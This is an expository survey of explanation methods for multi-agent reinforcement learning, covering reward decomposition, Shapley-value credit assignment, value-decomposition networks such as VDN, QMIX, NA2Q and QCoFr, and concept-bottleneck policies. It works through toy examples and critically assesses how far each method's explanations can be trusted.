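With ten or more types, the list of differences becomes hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Write Δ_c for the difference on type c:

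d = total size of the negative differences

MSX⁺ = smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d

In the example, d is 2, and the advantage of 3.5 on collisions exceeds it alone. If waiting also saved 0.3 points of battery power, the explanation would leave the battery out. A second set, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. It contains the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh what remains of MSX⁺ after its smallest advantage is removed. Here MSX⁺ has only one member, so nothing remains, and the loss on delivery is enough. If one action is better on every reward type, there is no trade-off to explain, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

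This breakdown explains the robot's priorities better than it explains cooperation. As with lifting the crate, the −4 for "go" depends on the partner. If the partner always gives way, the −4 might be −0.5 instead, and "go" would score higher than the alternative, 6.5 to 4.5. When the value is −4, the breakdown shows that collisions are the reason the robot doesn't go, but it leaves out the partner's role.

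### Parts that assume different futures

The breakdown also depends on how the agent learned it. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), used separate Q-values to speed up learning. It moves each one towards the reward just received plus the best future value for that type alone:

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

For the robot at the doorway, the delivery value would assume that the robot rushes from then on, while the collision value would assume that it keeps out of the way. No single robot can do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the action a⁺ that has the highest total Q-value, and update every type as if the agent will take it:

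r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

They prove that the table version of this method converges to the correct values for each type under the best policy.

They compared the methods in a small grid containing treasure, gold, a monster and cliffs. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its breakdown showed that the treasure value was calculated as if the agent would soon take the treasure, and the gold value as if it would first fetch some gold. Any move that kept the episode going was therefore credited with both rewards, while stepping up to the treasure, which ended the episode, was credited only with the treasure. The agents trained with the corrected method took the best route, and their breakdowns came very close to the exact values.

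Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA explanations can be misleading. The values were wrong as forecasts, since the agent never collected the gold, but the HRA agent chose its actions by adding up these values, so the breakdown accurately explains its choices. A developer who wants to know why the agent is stuck at the wall needs to see those wrong values.

### Three agents on one network

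*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a team. In the paper's simulation, an augmented-reality user, a virtual-reality user and a cloud gamer share one mobile base station. Each user has an agent that repeatedly sets the data rate of that user's video stream. A high rate improves the picture but can congest the network for everyone. The reward has separate parts for delay, the share of data packets that arrive, and the data rate. For each part, the whole team receives the score of the worst-off user.

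The team's value is now a double sum, over agents i and reward types c, with a weight σ for each part:

Q = Σ Σ σ_c,i Q_c,i

Packet delivery had the highest Q-value for almost every agent, distance and algorithm, so Iturria-Rivera and colleagues conclude that it matters most. This inference is weak because, in the doorway example, delivery had the highest value under both actions but the choice depended on collisions. The team reward also depends on the worst-off user, so a large delay value in one agent's breakdown may partly reflect someone else's delay.

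Iturria-Rivera and colleagues address the choice more directly by comparing actions. Because data rates form a long ordered list, they compare the chosen rate with the average of all higher rates, and then with the average of all lower ones. All the differences were positive, which they interpret as agents finding their chosen rate better on every reward type. But the printed formula starts from the highest Q-value for each type separately, and the highest value minus an average of the others cannot be negative. The formula would give no negative differences for the doorway either, although neither action there is better on both types. We can therefore learn little about the agents from the positive results. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also take an empty MSX⁺ to mean that all types are equally important, whereas in the original definition it means that one action is better on all of them.

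The decomposition was more clearly useful for training than for explanation. The best algorithm shares network layers between the reward types and gives more weight to types with high or variable rewards. It improved an index of user experience by 10.7 per cent on average over an existing rule-based method, while a plain decomposed version of the same algorithm improved it by 7.5 per cent. These gains are not evidence that explanations drawn from the Q-values are correct.

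### What people learn from reward bars

User studies have tested breakdowns of reward by type with single agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict which of four targets it would attack at each decision. One group saw bars for six reward types, another saw saliency maps of the inputs that influenced the agent, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

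Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't. How well people predicted the agent's next move varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. Understanding the agent's general goals doesn't seem to have made its individual moves easy to predict.

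The bars exposed an error that was hard to see in the agent's play. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy, though once trained it almost never attacked a friend. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the learning algorithm, which estimated values for an agent that still makes random exploratory moves. All eight participants who noticed the agent's "paranoia" had seen the bars.

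Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify different agents' top priorities in a driving game (127 participants) and in Pacman (159 participants). In both studies, participants who saw reward bars beside still images did this better than those who watched short videos. The bars did not make people more confident or satisfied than the better videos did, so asking users which explanation they liked would have missed the benefit.

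Some of that benefit comes from the task, because participants had to say whether an agent preferred speed or changing lanes, and the bars displayed values for both. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the question too well. Participants still had difficulty when the two preferences were close in strength. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw bars for the most important moments were right 55 per cent of the time.

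Septon and colleagues used HRA to train their agents. They correctly call the bars faithful in the sense that the agents act on these values, but the bars may still be poor predictions of the rewards the agents later receive. The studies also don't cover the case of the robot at the doorway, where a user needs to know what the agent expects from its partner as well.

### Dividing by agent

In the crate task, both robots had equal claims to the whole reward of 10. The Shapley value gives each team member the amount it adds to the reward when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Each robot at the crate adds 10 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, so each receives 5.

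For a team N with n agents, let v(S) be the reward that a group S would earn without the others. The Shapley value of agent i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before agent i. The second bracket is what agent i adds to the group.

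Suppose robot 1 can open a storeroom, and robots 2 and 3 can each carry out a box worth 6. Any robot working alone earns 0. Robots 1 and 2 earn 6 together, as do robots 1 and 3. Robots 2 and 3 earn 0 together because the door stays shut. All three together earn 12.

| Order of arrival | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
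| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

The shares add up to 12. Removing one robot at a time would instead give losses of 12, 6 and 6, which add up to 24 and so count the reward twice, as happened with the crate. The Shapley value also gives equal shares to agents that contribute equally to every group, and nothing to an agent that never changes the result.

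Shapley values don't show how the robots depend on one another. Three robots that work in separate buildings and earn 6, 3 and 3 on their own would have the same Shapley values as three robots that depend on one another and have their shared reward divided into 6, 3 and 3. To tell the two teams apart, we need the rewards of the smaller groups within each team, which the final shares don't show.

### Who replaces an absent agent?

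In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) calculated Shapley values for trained teams. The number of possible groups doubles with every added agent, so they sampled groups at random. For each group, they ran one episode with a given agent and one without it. They then averaged the difference in total reward over many pairs of episodes.

The first experiment used a pursuit game in which three predators hunt one prey. When the predators moved at different speeds, the fastest had the highest Shapley value and the slowest had a value near zero, in line with how often each caught the prey. When their speeds were equal, the values estimated by sampling differed from a full calculation over all groups by about 5 per cent on average. The agreement with catches gives the method some support, but catches are an incomplete measure of contribution, since a predator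 that cuts off the prey's escape may never catch anything itself.

In a second test, Heuillet and colleagues removed one of six agents from a team playing Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples but can kill a tree by stripping it bare. Five of the agents had nearly equal Shapley values. The sixth, which wandered around without picking apples and sometimes hit the edge of the map, had a value close to zero. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The Shapley values had identified a lazy agent that could not be detected from the total reward alone.

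An agent cannot always be removed from a simulator as the formula assumes. The game may need six players, and the other agents have learned to act around a full team. Heuillet and colleagues instead tried making the "absent" agent stand still, act at random or copy the actions of a teammate who was present. In Harvest, the values obtained with a motionless agent and with copied actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average. That is a large gap, since an even split of 450 among the five productive agents would give each of them 90. The values obtained with random and copied actions differed by only 20.5.

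In the storeroom example, the shares can depend on what replaces an absent robot. If the substitute for robot 1 stands still, the door stays shut and the shares are 6, 3 and 3, as before. If the substitute instead moves at random and bumps the door open half the time, robots 2 and 3 can expect 6 together without the real robot 1, and either of them alone can expect 3. The Shapley values then become 3, 4.5 and 4.5, so robot 1 goes from the largest share to the smallest even though no trained robot has changed its behaviour.

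Heuillet and colleagues prefer the motionless substitute, which they call the most faithful of the three, because random movement causes damage, such as killing trees. It is a sensible default, but an idle agent can still block a corridor. Its teammates may also perform badly with an unfamiliar partner, as the Hanabi agents did, and a Shapley value would count the resulting loss as the missing agent's contribution. Each Shapley value therefore depends on the substitute used, which researchers should report alongside it.

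These values are averages over many episodes, and Heuillet and colleagues say that the values cannot explain a single action or episode. The values also contain no information about when rewards arrive, so they cannot show whether a team harvests steadily or strips the trees early.

### Dividing by agent and moment

Timing matters most when the environment gives a reward only at the end of an episode. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built such a game, Alice & Bob, in *STAS*. Both agents start in locked rooms. Alice must touch a key that opens Bob's door, and Bob must then find the key that opens hers. If both reach the treasure in time, the team receives 200 points, less small penalties for hitting walls. Alice gets no signal during the episode that touching the key was useful.

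STAS trains a transformer to spread the final reward over every agent and every time step. It works as follows:

1. For each agent, one attention module combines the current observation and action with earlier ones. A mask blocks attention to later steps.
2. At each step, a second attention module estimates what an agent adds to a group of teammates. Another mask hides the teammates outside the group.
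3. The method samples several groups and averages the estimates, which gives an approximate Shapley value for that agent at that step.
4. Training adjusts the network so that all these values add up to the final reward.

The objective for an episode with final reward r is

loss = (r − Σ Σ φ(i, t))²

where the sums run over agents i and time steps t. Each agent then learns its own policy with φ(i, t) as its reward, so Alice can receive credit at the moment she touches the key.

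STAS reached the treasure in about 90 per cent of episodes after 30,000 training episodes. SQDDPG, an earlier method based on Shapley values, reached about 65 per cent and took more than twice as long. In the pursuit game and a navigation task, STAS also outperformed the methods it was compared with. Sampling one group per estimate gave the worst and least stable results, while three groups did almost as well as five.

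These results show that the credits are useful for training, but it is much less certain that they are accurate. If two agents earn 10 in an episode of two steps, four credits of 2.5 satisfy the objective, and so do one credit of 10 and three of 0. Fitting many episodes rules out some divisions, but the network can still shift credit from one agent to another without changing any total.

The credits STAS computes may not be accurate Shapley values. Heuillet and colleagues ran episodes with partial teams and measured what they earned, whereas STAS has data only from complete teams and uses the masked network to estimate what a smaller group would have added. Chen and colleagues say they believe this preserves the properties of a true marginal contribution, but they offer no proof. The printed formula also doesn't fully hide a teammate, unless the code handles the mask differently. It multiplies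 the hidden teammate's attention score by zero, and softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight, like the lamp's 0.09 in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues checked the meaning of the credits only once, in the pursuit game. Over 1,000 episodes, they compared each predator's credit with its closeness to the prey. The correlation was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for SQDDPG and −0.16 for QMIX, a method that builds the team's value from the values of single agents. For STAS, closeness therefore accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in credit. The rest could be error or deserved credit for predators that block an escape route from a distance. Alice & Bob would allow a sharper test, because the decisive moments are known in advance. The team would lose the treasure if either agent were prevented from touching its key, so both moments should receive a large share of the credit. Chen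 and colleagues report how often the pair reached the treasure, but not how the credit was distributed.

Even accurate credits would explain the training signal rather than Alice's decision, because once trained she does not compute them, just as she does not use a central critic. Splitting a Q-value by type does help explain the decision, because the agent adds up the parts each time it chooses.

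*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a successor to *STAS*, presents TAR², which also spreads a rare team reward over agents and time steps. TAR² learned faster and achieved higher final returns than strong alternatives in a lightweight version of SMAC and in a football simulator. The paper also claims that the redistribution preserves the optimal policy, so the best behaviour under the new rewards is also best under the original one.

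Without that guarantee, a bad division of credit could teach the agents to pursue the wrong goal. But many divisions satisfy the guarantee, so it cannot identify the right explanation. For example, giving every agent the full team reward also preserves the optimal policy, but doesn't show how much each agent contributed.

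## Can a team's value be written as a sum of readable terms?

Value decomposition is more directly tied to an agent's decisions than the credits in STAS are. It builds the team's Q-value from one number per agent, and each agent later uses its own number to choose an action. If the team's value is the sum of these numbers, it seems we could read each agent's contribution from its number.

### A plain sum

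The value-decomposition network (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced, gives each agent a network that estimates a value from that agent's own history τ and action a. The team's value is the total:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + Q₂(τ₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

Training compares only this total with the team's reward and uses the error to adjust every agent's network. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own network, so the total is no longer needed.

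This works only if the agents' separate choices form the joint action that is best for the team. Researchers call this condition individual-global-max (IGM):

best joint action under Q_tot = (best action under Q₁, …, best action under Qₙ)

A plain sum always meets the condition, since raising one term raises the total. But the condition concerns the estimated value, so if Q_tot is wrong, the agents may coordinate on a bad joint action.

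The crate task, which pays 10 if both robots lift and 0 otherwise, has no exact plain sum. In a sum, switching from "stay" to "lift" must add the same amount whatever the partner does, but here it adds 10 in one case and nothing in the other. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error makes these predictions:

| | Robot B lifts | Robot B stays |
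|---|---|---|
| **Robot A lifts** | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| **Robot A stays** | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Every entry in the table is off by 2.5, but lifting together still has the highest value, so robots using the table would cooperate perfectly.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what the individual terms contain. They assume that agents choose independently while collecting data and that each observation reveals the full state. In the simplest version, agent i's term for an action is

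Qᵢ(aᵢ) = average return with aᵢ − [(n − 1)/n] × overall average return + wᵢ

The first average is over whatever the teammates did in the data. For a robot at the crate, "lift" gets 5 − ½ × 2.5 = 3.75 and "stay" gets 0 − ½ × 2.5 = −1.25. The last part, wᵢ, can be any number, as long as the wᵢ add up to zero across the team. The robots' terms for "lift" could therefore be 103.75 and −96.25 instead of 3.75 each, with the same total and the same behaviour. Only the gap of 5 between a robot's terms for "lift" and "stay" is fixed, so we can't tell which robot contributed more by comparing robot A's term with robot B's.

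Even that gap depends on the data. If both robots lift 90 per cent of the time, it grows to 9, and the predictions become 9.9 for lifting together, 0.9 for lifting alone and −8.1 for both staying. The sum is now almost right for the team's usual behaviour but badly wrong for actions it rarely takes. If the robots lift more often as training goes on, the terms will make lifting look more valuable, even though nothing about the crate has changed.

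*Diversity Through Exclusion* (DTE, 2023) describes the credit VDN gives an agent as depending on how well the agent's state and action predict the team's return. Suppose some crates are worth 10 and others 20, and only robot B can see the labels showing their value. If both robots always lift, robot B's term will be higher for the more valuable crates, while robot A's stays the same. Robot B gets the extra credit because it has better information, though both robots did the same work.

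### Monotonic mixing

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values. The weights of this mixing network cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

That is enough to satisfy IGM. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute the weights from the full state, so how much an agent's value matters can vary greatly between situations.

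QMIX can fit the crate task because the output of the rule "10 if both values are high, otherwise 0" never falls when a value rises. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that QMIX clearly outperformed VDN in tests on SMAC, and that a flexible mixing network with access to the state was necessary for consistent results.

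QMIX's mixing network makes the agents' values even harder to read than they are in VDN. If a robot's values for "stay" and "lift" changed from 0 and 1 to 0 and 100, the mixing network could adjust and return the same team value. Only the order of an agent's action values is therefore meaningful in QMIX, whereas in VDN the size of the gap between them also has a meaning. Rashid and colleagues point out that the individual values in both methods are technically utilities, because none of them estimates an expected return on its own.

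QMIX also cannot represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, use a two-armed robot as an example. Lifting together earns R, lifting alone costs P, and doing nothing together earns 0. An arm should lift if the other lifts and stay if the other stays, so neither action can have the higher value in every case. They show that an arm that judges its actions by their average results will learn not to lift when

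R/P < (2p − 1)/(1 − p)

where p is the probability that each arm stays. With R = 10 and P = 5, this happens once p exceeds 0.75. An arm that explores at random among five actions, only one of which is "lift", has p = 0.8. Its average is −2 for lifting and −1 for staying, so both arms learn to stay, and each then has even less reason to lift. Their own method avoids the average by estimating an agent's value separately for the different actions of the teammates it can see.

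This limit comes from monotonicity and is stricter than IGM requires. Even though the penalty makes the table non-monotonic, both arms could still give "lift" their highest value and so agree with the best joint action. Wang and colleagues discuss QPLEX, a method that can represent any team value compatible with IGM, and prove that learning with such a flexible form converges to the correct values in their setting. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the restriction on QMIX's weights, which also removes the built-in guarantee that the agents' separate choices will agree with the best joint action. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that the restriction is hard to justify for teams of language models, because a message's effect depends so much on its context.

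None of these changes makes the mixing easier to follow. A person still has to interpret a neural network to see how robot A's value was combined with robot B's.

### Adding terms for pairs

The plain sum for the crate is 2.5 too low when the robots do the same thing and 2.5 too high when they do different things. A term that depends on both robots' actions together can correct this by adding 2.5 in the first case and subtracting 2.5 in the second. The predictions are then exactly 10, 0, 0 and 0.

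Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, build the team's value from terms of this kind:

Q_tot = f₀ + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Each f is a small neural network with only one or two inputs, so a researcher can plot it as a curve or a heatmap. The credits α are positive weights that add up to 1. An attention mechanism computes them from the full state and a compressed version of each agent's history. A decoder also turns each compressed history into a mask meant to highlight the parts of the agent's observation that the agent treats as relevant.

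Liu, Zhu and Chen tested the method on 12 SMAC battles and report the best or nearly the best results on all of them. Adding terms for groups of three improved performance in three hard battles. They still stopped at pairs, because terms for larger groups are hard to draw and a large team has very many possible groups.

In a foraging game where some food is too heavy for one agent, the researchers show a moment when two agents had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03 and a pair credit of 0.10. The researchers take this to mean that the agents had learned to eat the food together. But a credit is only the weight on a term, so we also need to know the size of the term. The lamp, for example, had an attention weight of 0.09 but produced more than half of the output.

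### What counts as zero?

Even an exact sum does not settle how much of the value belongs to the pair. Write x = +1 if a robot lifts and x = −1 if it stays. The crate table is then

Q = 2.5 + 2.5x_A + 2.5x_B + 2.5x_A x_B

Each robot has an individual term of 2.5, and the pair has another 2.5. But we could just as well write x = 1 for "lift" and x = 0 for "stay":

Q = 10x_A x_B

Now the individual terms have disappeared and the pair has all 10. If we instead treat lifting as normal, with s = 1 for a robot that stays and s = 0 for one that lifts, we get

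Q = 10 − 10s_A − 10s_B + 10s_A s_B

These formulas agree on all four outcomes. They divide the reward for lifting together very differently:

| Coding | Constant | Robot A | Robot B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift = +1, stay = −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lift = 1, stay = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lift = 0, stay = 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first coding measures contributions relative to the average of the four outcomes, the second relative to both robots staying, and the third relative to both robots lifting. No experiment with the robots could show which division is correct, because all three codings give the same predictions. The statement "the pair contributed 10" is therefore incomplete without "compared with both robots staying". Shapley values require a similar choice, because someone has to decide what an absent agent does.

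NA2Q's restrictions remove some of this freedom. Its terms must never fall when an agent's value rises, and the pair term in the first coding breaks that rule because it drops from 2.5 to −2.5 when robot A lifts while robot B stays. For the crate, the only exact solution NA2Q allows, apart from shifts in the constants, puts the whole 10 in the pair term. But suppose a robot working alone could drag the crate partway and earn 4. NA2Q could then give each robot an individual term of 4 and the pair an extra 2, or put everything in the pair term. The first result would suggest that the robots work mostly on their own, and the second that they work only as a pair. Both fit the table, and nothing in training favors the more informative one.

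Researchers could define the terms by a rule, such as requiring every pair term to average zero over the data. The terms would then be comparable, but they would change whenever the data did.

### QCoFr and larger groups

A team of ten has 45 pairs but 1,023 possible groups, so listing a term for each group soon becomes impractical. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, propose a compact alternative called QCoFr. It mixes the agents' values through continued fractions, which they call ladders:

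ladder = 1 / (w₁·Q + 1 / (w₂·Q + … + 1 / (w_d·Q)))

Each w·Q is a weighted sum of all the agents' values, and d is the depth of the ladder. The team's value is a weighted sum of several ladders, and the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of agents. To read the result, Xu and colleagues expand the ladders into a sum of products. They interpret the coefficient of a product such as Q₃Q₄ as the interaction between agents 3 and 4, and use d to set the size of the largest interactions.

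An information bottleneck helps to set the weight of each ladder. It compresses an agent's internal memory h into a short message m, and training maximises

I(m; u*) − β I(m; h)

where u* is the best action and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message should predict the best action while keeping as little else as possible, and β controls the balance. The ladder weights then depend on these messages and the full state. The bottleneck filters out distractions, but the message is still a list of numbers without names.

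The expansion is harder to interpret than it first appears. Take two robots and a ladder of depth 2 with all weights equal to 1, and write x for Q_A + Q_B:

1 / (x + 1/x) = x / (1 + x²) = x − x³ + x⁵ − …

This series has no x² term, so the product Q_A Q_B never appears. The lowest-order interactions between robots are cubic terms such as Q_A²Q_B. Adding constants to the weighted sums would restore the missing product. The code may do this, but the printed formula has no constants. The series also works only when x is between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the ladder equals 0.4 but the first two terms of the series are 2 and −8, so the terms cannot be read as shares of the total.

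The same example raises doubts about IGM. As x rises from 1 to 2, the ladder's output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so a higher value for one agent can lower the value for the team. Xu and colleagues say that they satisfy IGM by making every layer's output non-negative, but a non-negative function can still decrease. Unless the code imposes a further restriction, agents that follow their own values could miss the best joint action. This may not matter much in practice, since a version that deliberately relaxed IGM did as well or slightly better in a separate test on three SMAC battles.

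### Benchmark results

Xu and colleagues compared QCoFr with nine other methods, including VDN, QMIX and NA2Q, and trained each one five times per task. QCoFr was competitive in two foraging tasks and did best in almost all of the six SMAC battles, with the clearest advantage in the hardest ones. They report that it also did best in three SMACv2 battles with five units on each side. They show learning curves with the spread across runs but no significance tests, so small differences between methods are hard to judge.

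Their tests with parts removed give a better idea of where the improvement comes from:

- A version in which every ladder contains only one agent's value, so that no agents interact, did much worse, especially in a battle of six units against eight.
- Removing the bottleneck slowed learning and lowered the win rate. Even a ladder of depth 1 with the bottleneck outperformed QMIX.
- NA2Q improved when it received the same bottleneck, but remained behind QCoFr in three very hard battles.

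Both the interactions and the bottleneck therefore seem to help. In the battle of six against eight, performance was best at depth 6 and worse at greater depths, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They chose the depth separately for each battle, from 2 to 6, and describe this as a limitation. The choice also affects the explanations, because it partly determines the largest group that can appear in one.

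### Matching scores to a replay

The main evidence that QCoFr's terms are meaningful comes from Xu and colleagues watching battles alongside the scores. In the SMAC battle 3s_vs_5z, three ranged units called Stalkers face five Zealots, which fight at close range. A good tactic is kiting, in which a unit retreats just ahead of its pursuers so that they land few blows.

At the start of the episode, agent 2 drew four enemies away while agents 1 and 3 killed the fifth. Agent 2 had the highest individual score, 1.337, and agents 1 and 3 had the highest pair score. Later, agent 3 led two enemies away and its score rose. The pair score of agents 1 and 2, which were now fighting together, also rose. The scores evened out once all three regrouped. Xu and colleagues conclude that QCoFr "faithfully attributes" contributions to individuals and groups.

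This is better evidence than a single frame, because the scores changed when the agents swapped roles. But it shows only that the scores are plausible. Nobody specified in advance which scores would count against the method, and someone who already knows the scores can usually find a reason for them in the replay.

NA2Q's results for the same battle show how easily this happens. In one frame, agent 2 scored 1.089 while kiting, which Liu, Zhu and Chen explain by the importance of kiting. They then trained ten models with different random seeds and recorded 32 rounds with each. Agent 2's contribution was mostly negative in these rounds, which they suggest is because kiting got it killed earlier. Both findings can be true, since a single frame may differ from the average. But if kiting can explain both a high score and a low one, neither score is strong evidence for the explanation. The three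 Stalkers are also identical, so different agents may have done the kiting in different training runs, in which case the average for "agent 2" mixes several roles.

Scores for retreating agents are similarly hard to interpret. In a battle of five marines against six, agent 1 withdrew with low health and QCoFr gave it a score of 0.552, compared with 3.884 and 3.339 for two pairs that were firing at the same enemy. Xu and colleagues say that agent 1 was not contributing. But a wounded marine that survives can shoot again later, so a high score could have been explained as credit for a good retreat. The scores are also ambiguous because Xu and colleagues call them both weights and contributions. A weight of 3.884 has to be multiplied by the agents' values to give an amount of reward.

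Testing the explanation's faithfulness would require an intervention. Researchers could replace agent 2's kiting with a specified alternative in many battles and check whether the loss of reward matches agent 2's score. They could also remove the pair term for agents 1 and 3 and check whether the estimated value of their joint attack falls as the explanation predicts. Repeating these tests across training runs would show whether the terms describe the battle or only one team's convention.

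As Liu, Zhu and Chen say, their curves show how NA2Q computes its estimate of the team's value. The curves are faithful to that calculation, but they don't explain why an agent chooses an action. Agent 2 kites because that action has the highest value in its own network, an ordinary recurrent network that nobody can read. We cannot tell from a score of 1.337 whether it retreated because four enemies were close, because its health was low or because its teammates were elsewhere. CMQ, which adds human-named concepts to value decomposition, tries to supply reasons of this kind.

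## Can agents be made to decide through human concepts?

A concept bottleneck is meant to show the reasons behind a decision such as the Stalker's retreat. It is a layer in the middle of a network whose outputs represent quantities that people have named, such as "own health" or "distance to teammate 1". The later layers receive only these outputs, so the observation can influence the action only through them:

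observation → concepts → action

The design comes from image classification. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the example of a network that estimates joint spacing and bone spurs from a knee scan, then grades the arthritis from those estimates alone.

### Correcting a mistake about a partner

Training has to produce accurate concepts as well as good actions, so the loss has two parts:

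loss = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_C adds up the errors in the concept estimates, using squared error for a number such as a distance and log loss for a yes-or-no concept. The factor λ sets how much these errors count.

Somebody has to choose the concepts, and training needs the correct value of each one at every step. Grupen takes these values from the simulator, which already tracks every agent and object. They would be harder to get outside a simulator.

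Suppose robot A has two concepts, its own distance from the crate and its partner's, both in metres. "Stay" always scores 0, and the score for "lift" is

score(lift) = 3 − 2 × own distance − 2 × partner's distance

Robot B is in position, but glare on the camera leads robot A's network to place it 2 metres away. A supervisor notices the error and overwrites the estimate.

| | Before correction | After correction |
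|---|---|---|
| Own distance | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's distance | 2 | 0 |
| Score for "lift" | −1 | 3 |
| Score for "stay" | 0 | 0 |
| Action | Stay | Lift |

The correction also shows where the fault was. Robot A lifts once the distance is right, so the mistake was in perception. If it had stayed even with the right distance, the mistake would have been in the layers that turn concepts into actions.

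### A game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier work that used concepts in reinforcement learning when they wrote *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a team of defenders to tag attackers, which followed scripted strategies, before any attacker reached a goal.

The researchers chose five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is within range, which strategy the attackers are using, which attacker to pursue, and each attacker's relative orientation and position. They supplied the correct values during training. Their "hard" model acts on these concepts alone. Their "soft" model uses only the first three, plus a residual layer that passes on extra, unnamed information. They also trained a baseline without concepts.

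The table gives the defenders' win rates. "Corrected" means that a program replaced every wrong concept at every step.

| Setting | No concepts | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2v2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Simulation, 3v3 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Simulation, 5v5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Physical robots, 2v2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

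The robots moved differently from their simulated versions, and the hard model's concept errors grew sharply. It won 5 of 20 games without corrections and 19 with them. With only orientation and position corrected, it won 16. Correcting the soft model didn't help, which Zabounidis and colleagues attribute to its lack of concepts for orientation and position.

These results are good evidence that the hard model's problem was estimating concepts, not using them. They are weaker evidence about human supervision, since nobody could correct every concept at every step. The baseline was also weak. It had learned to drive in circles and constantly try to tag, whatever the attackers did, which is probably why its performance didn't drop when it moved to real robots.

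Zabounidis and colleagues also overwrote concepts with wrong values. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same attacker lowered the win rate, so the team won partly by dividing the attackers between the defenders.

### Overwriting what an agent believes about its teammate

Grupen used this kind of overwriting, or intervention, to test for cooperation. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2022 workshop paper by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, presented an early version under the name Concept Bottleneck Policies. Each of Grupen's agents has its own network. In a cooking game similar to Overcooked, the agents' concepts include each cook's position and orientation, what each cook is carrying, and the contents and progress of the cooking pot. Grupen chose and named all the concepts before training.

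The test replaces an agent's concepts about its teammate with a fixed value, such as zero, and measures the change in reward:

effect = average reward normally − average reward with the concepts overwritten

If an agent relies on its teammate's behaviour, overwriting its concepts about the teammate should disrupt its own behaviour. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the cooks could work together or separately. In one trained team, one cook brought tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes and soup. Overwriting the teammate concepts made this team's reward collapse. In another team, the cooks worked on opposite sides, and overwriting the concepts did not lower the reward. The score alone would not have distinguished these teams, because both ways of working can complete the task.

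Grupen then averaged the effect over many teams in each of several kitchens. Where the cooks had to pass items across a counter that divided the room, the overwritten teams earned almost nothing. The effect was mildest in the kitchen with two full sets of equipment.

Grupen overwrote one teammate concept at a time to find out which ones the coordinated cooks relied on. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered the reward. This might have been an artefact of feeding the network a value it had never encountered, so Grupen repeated the test with orientations that were common during play, and the reward still dropped. But when Grupen trained new teams without an orientation concept, they relied mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

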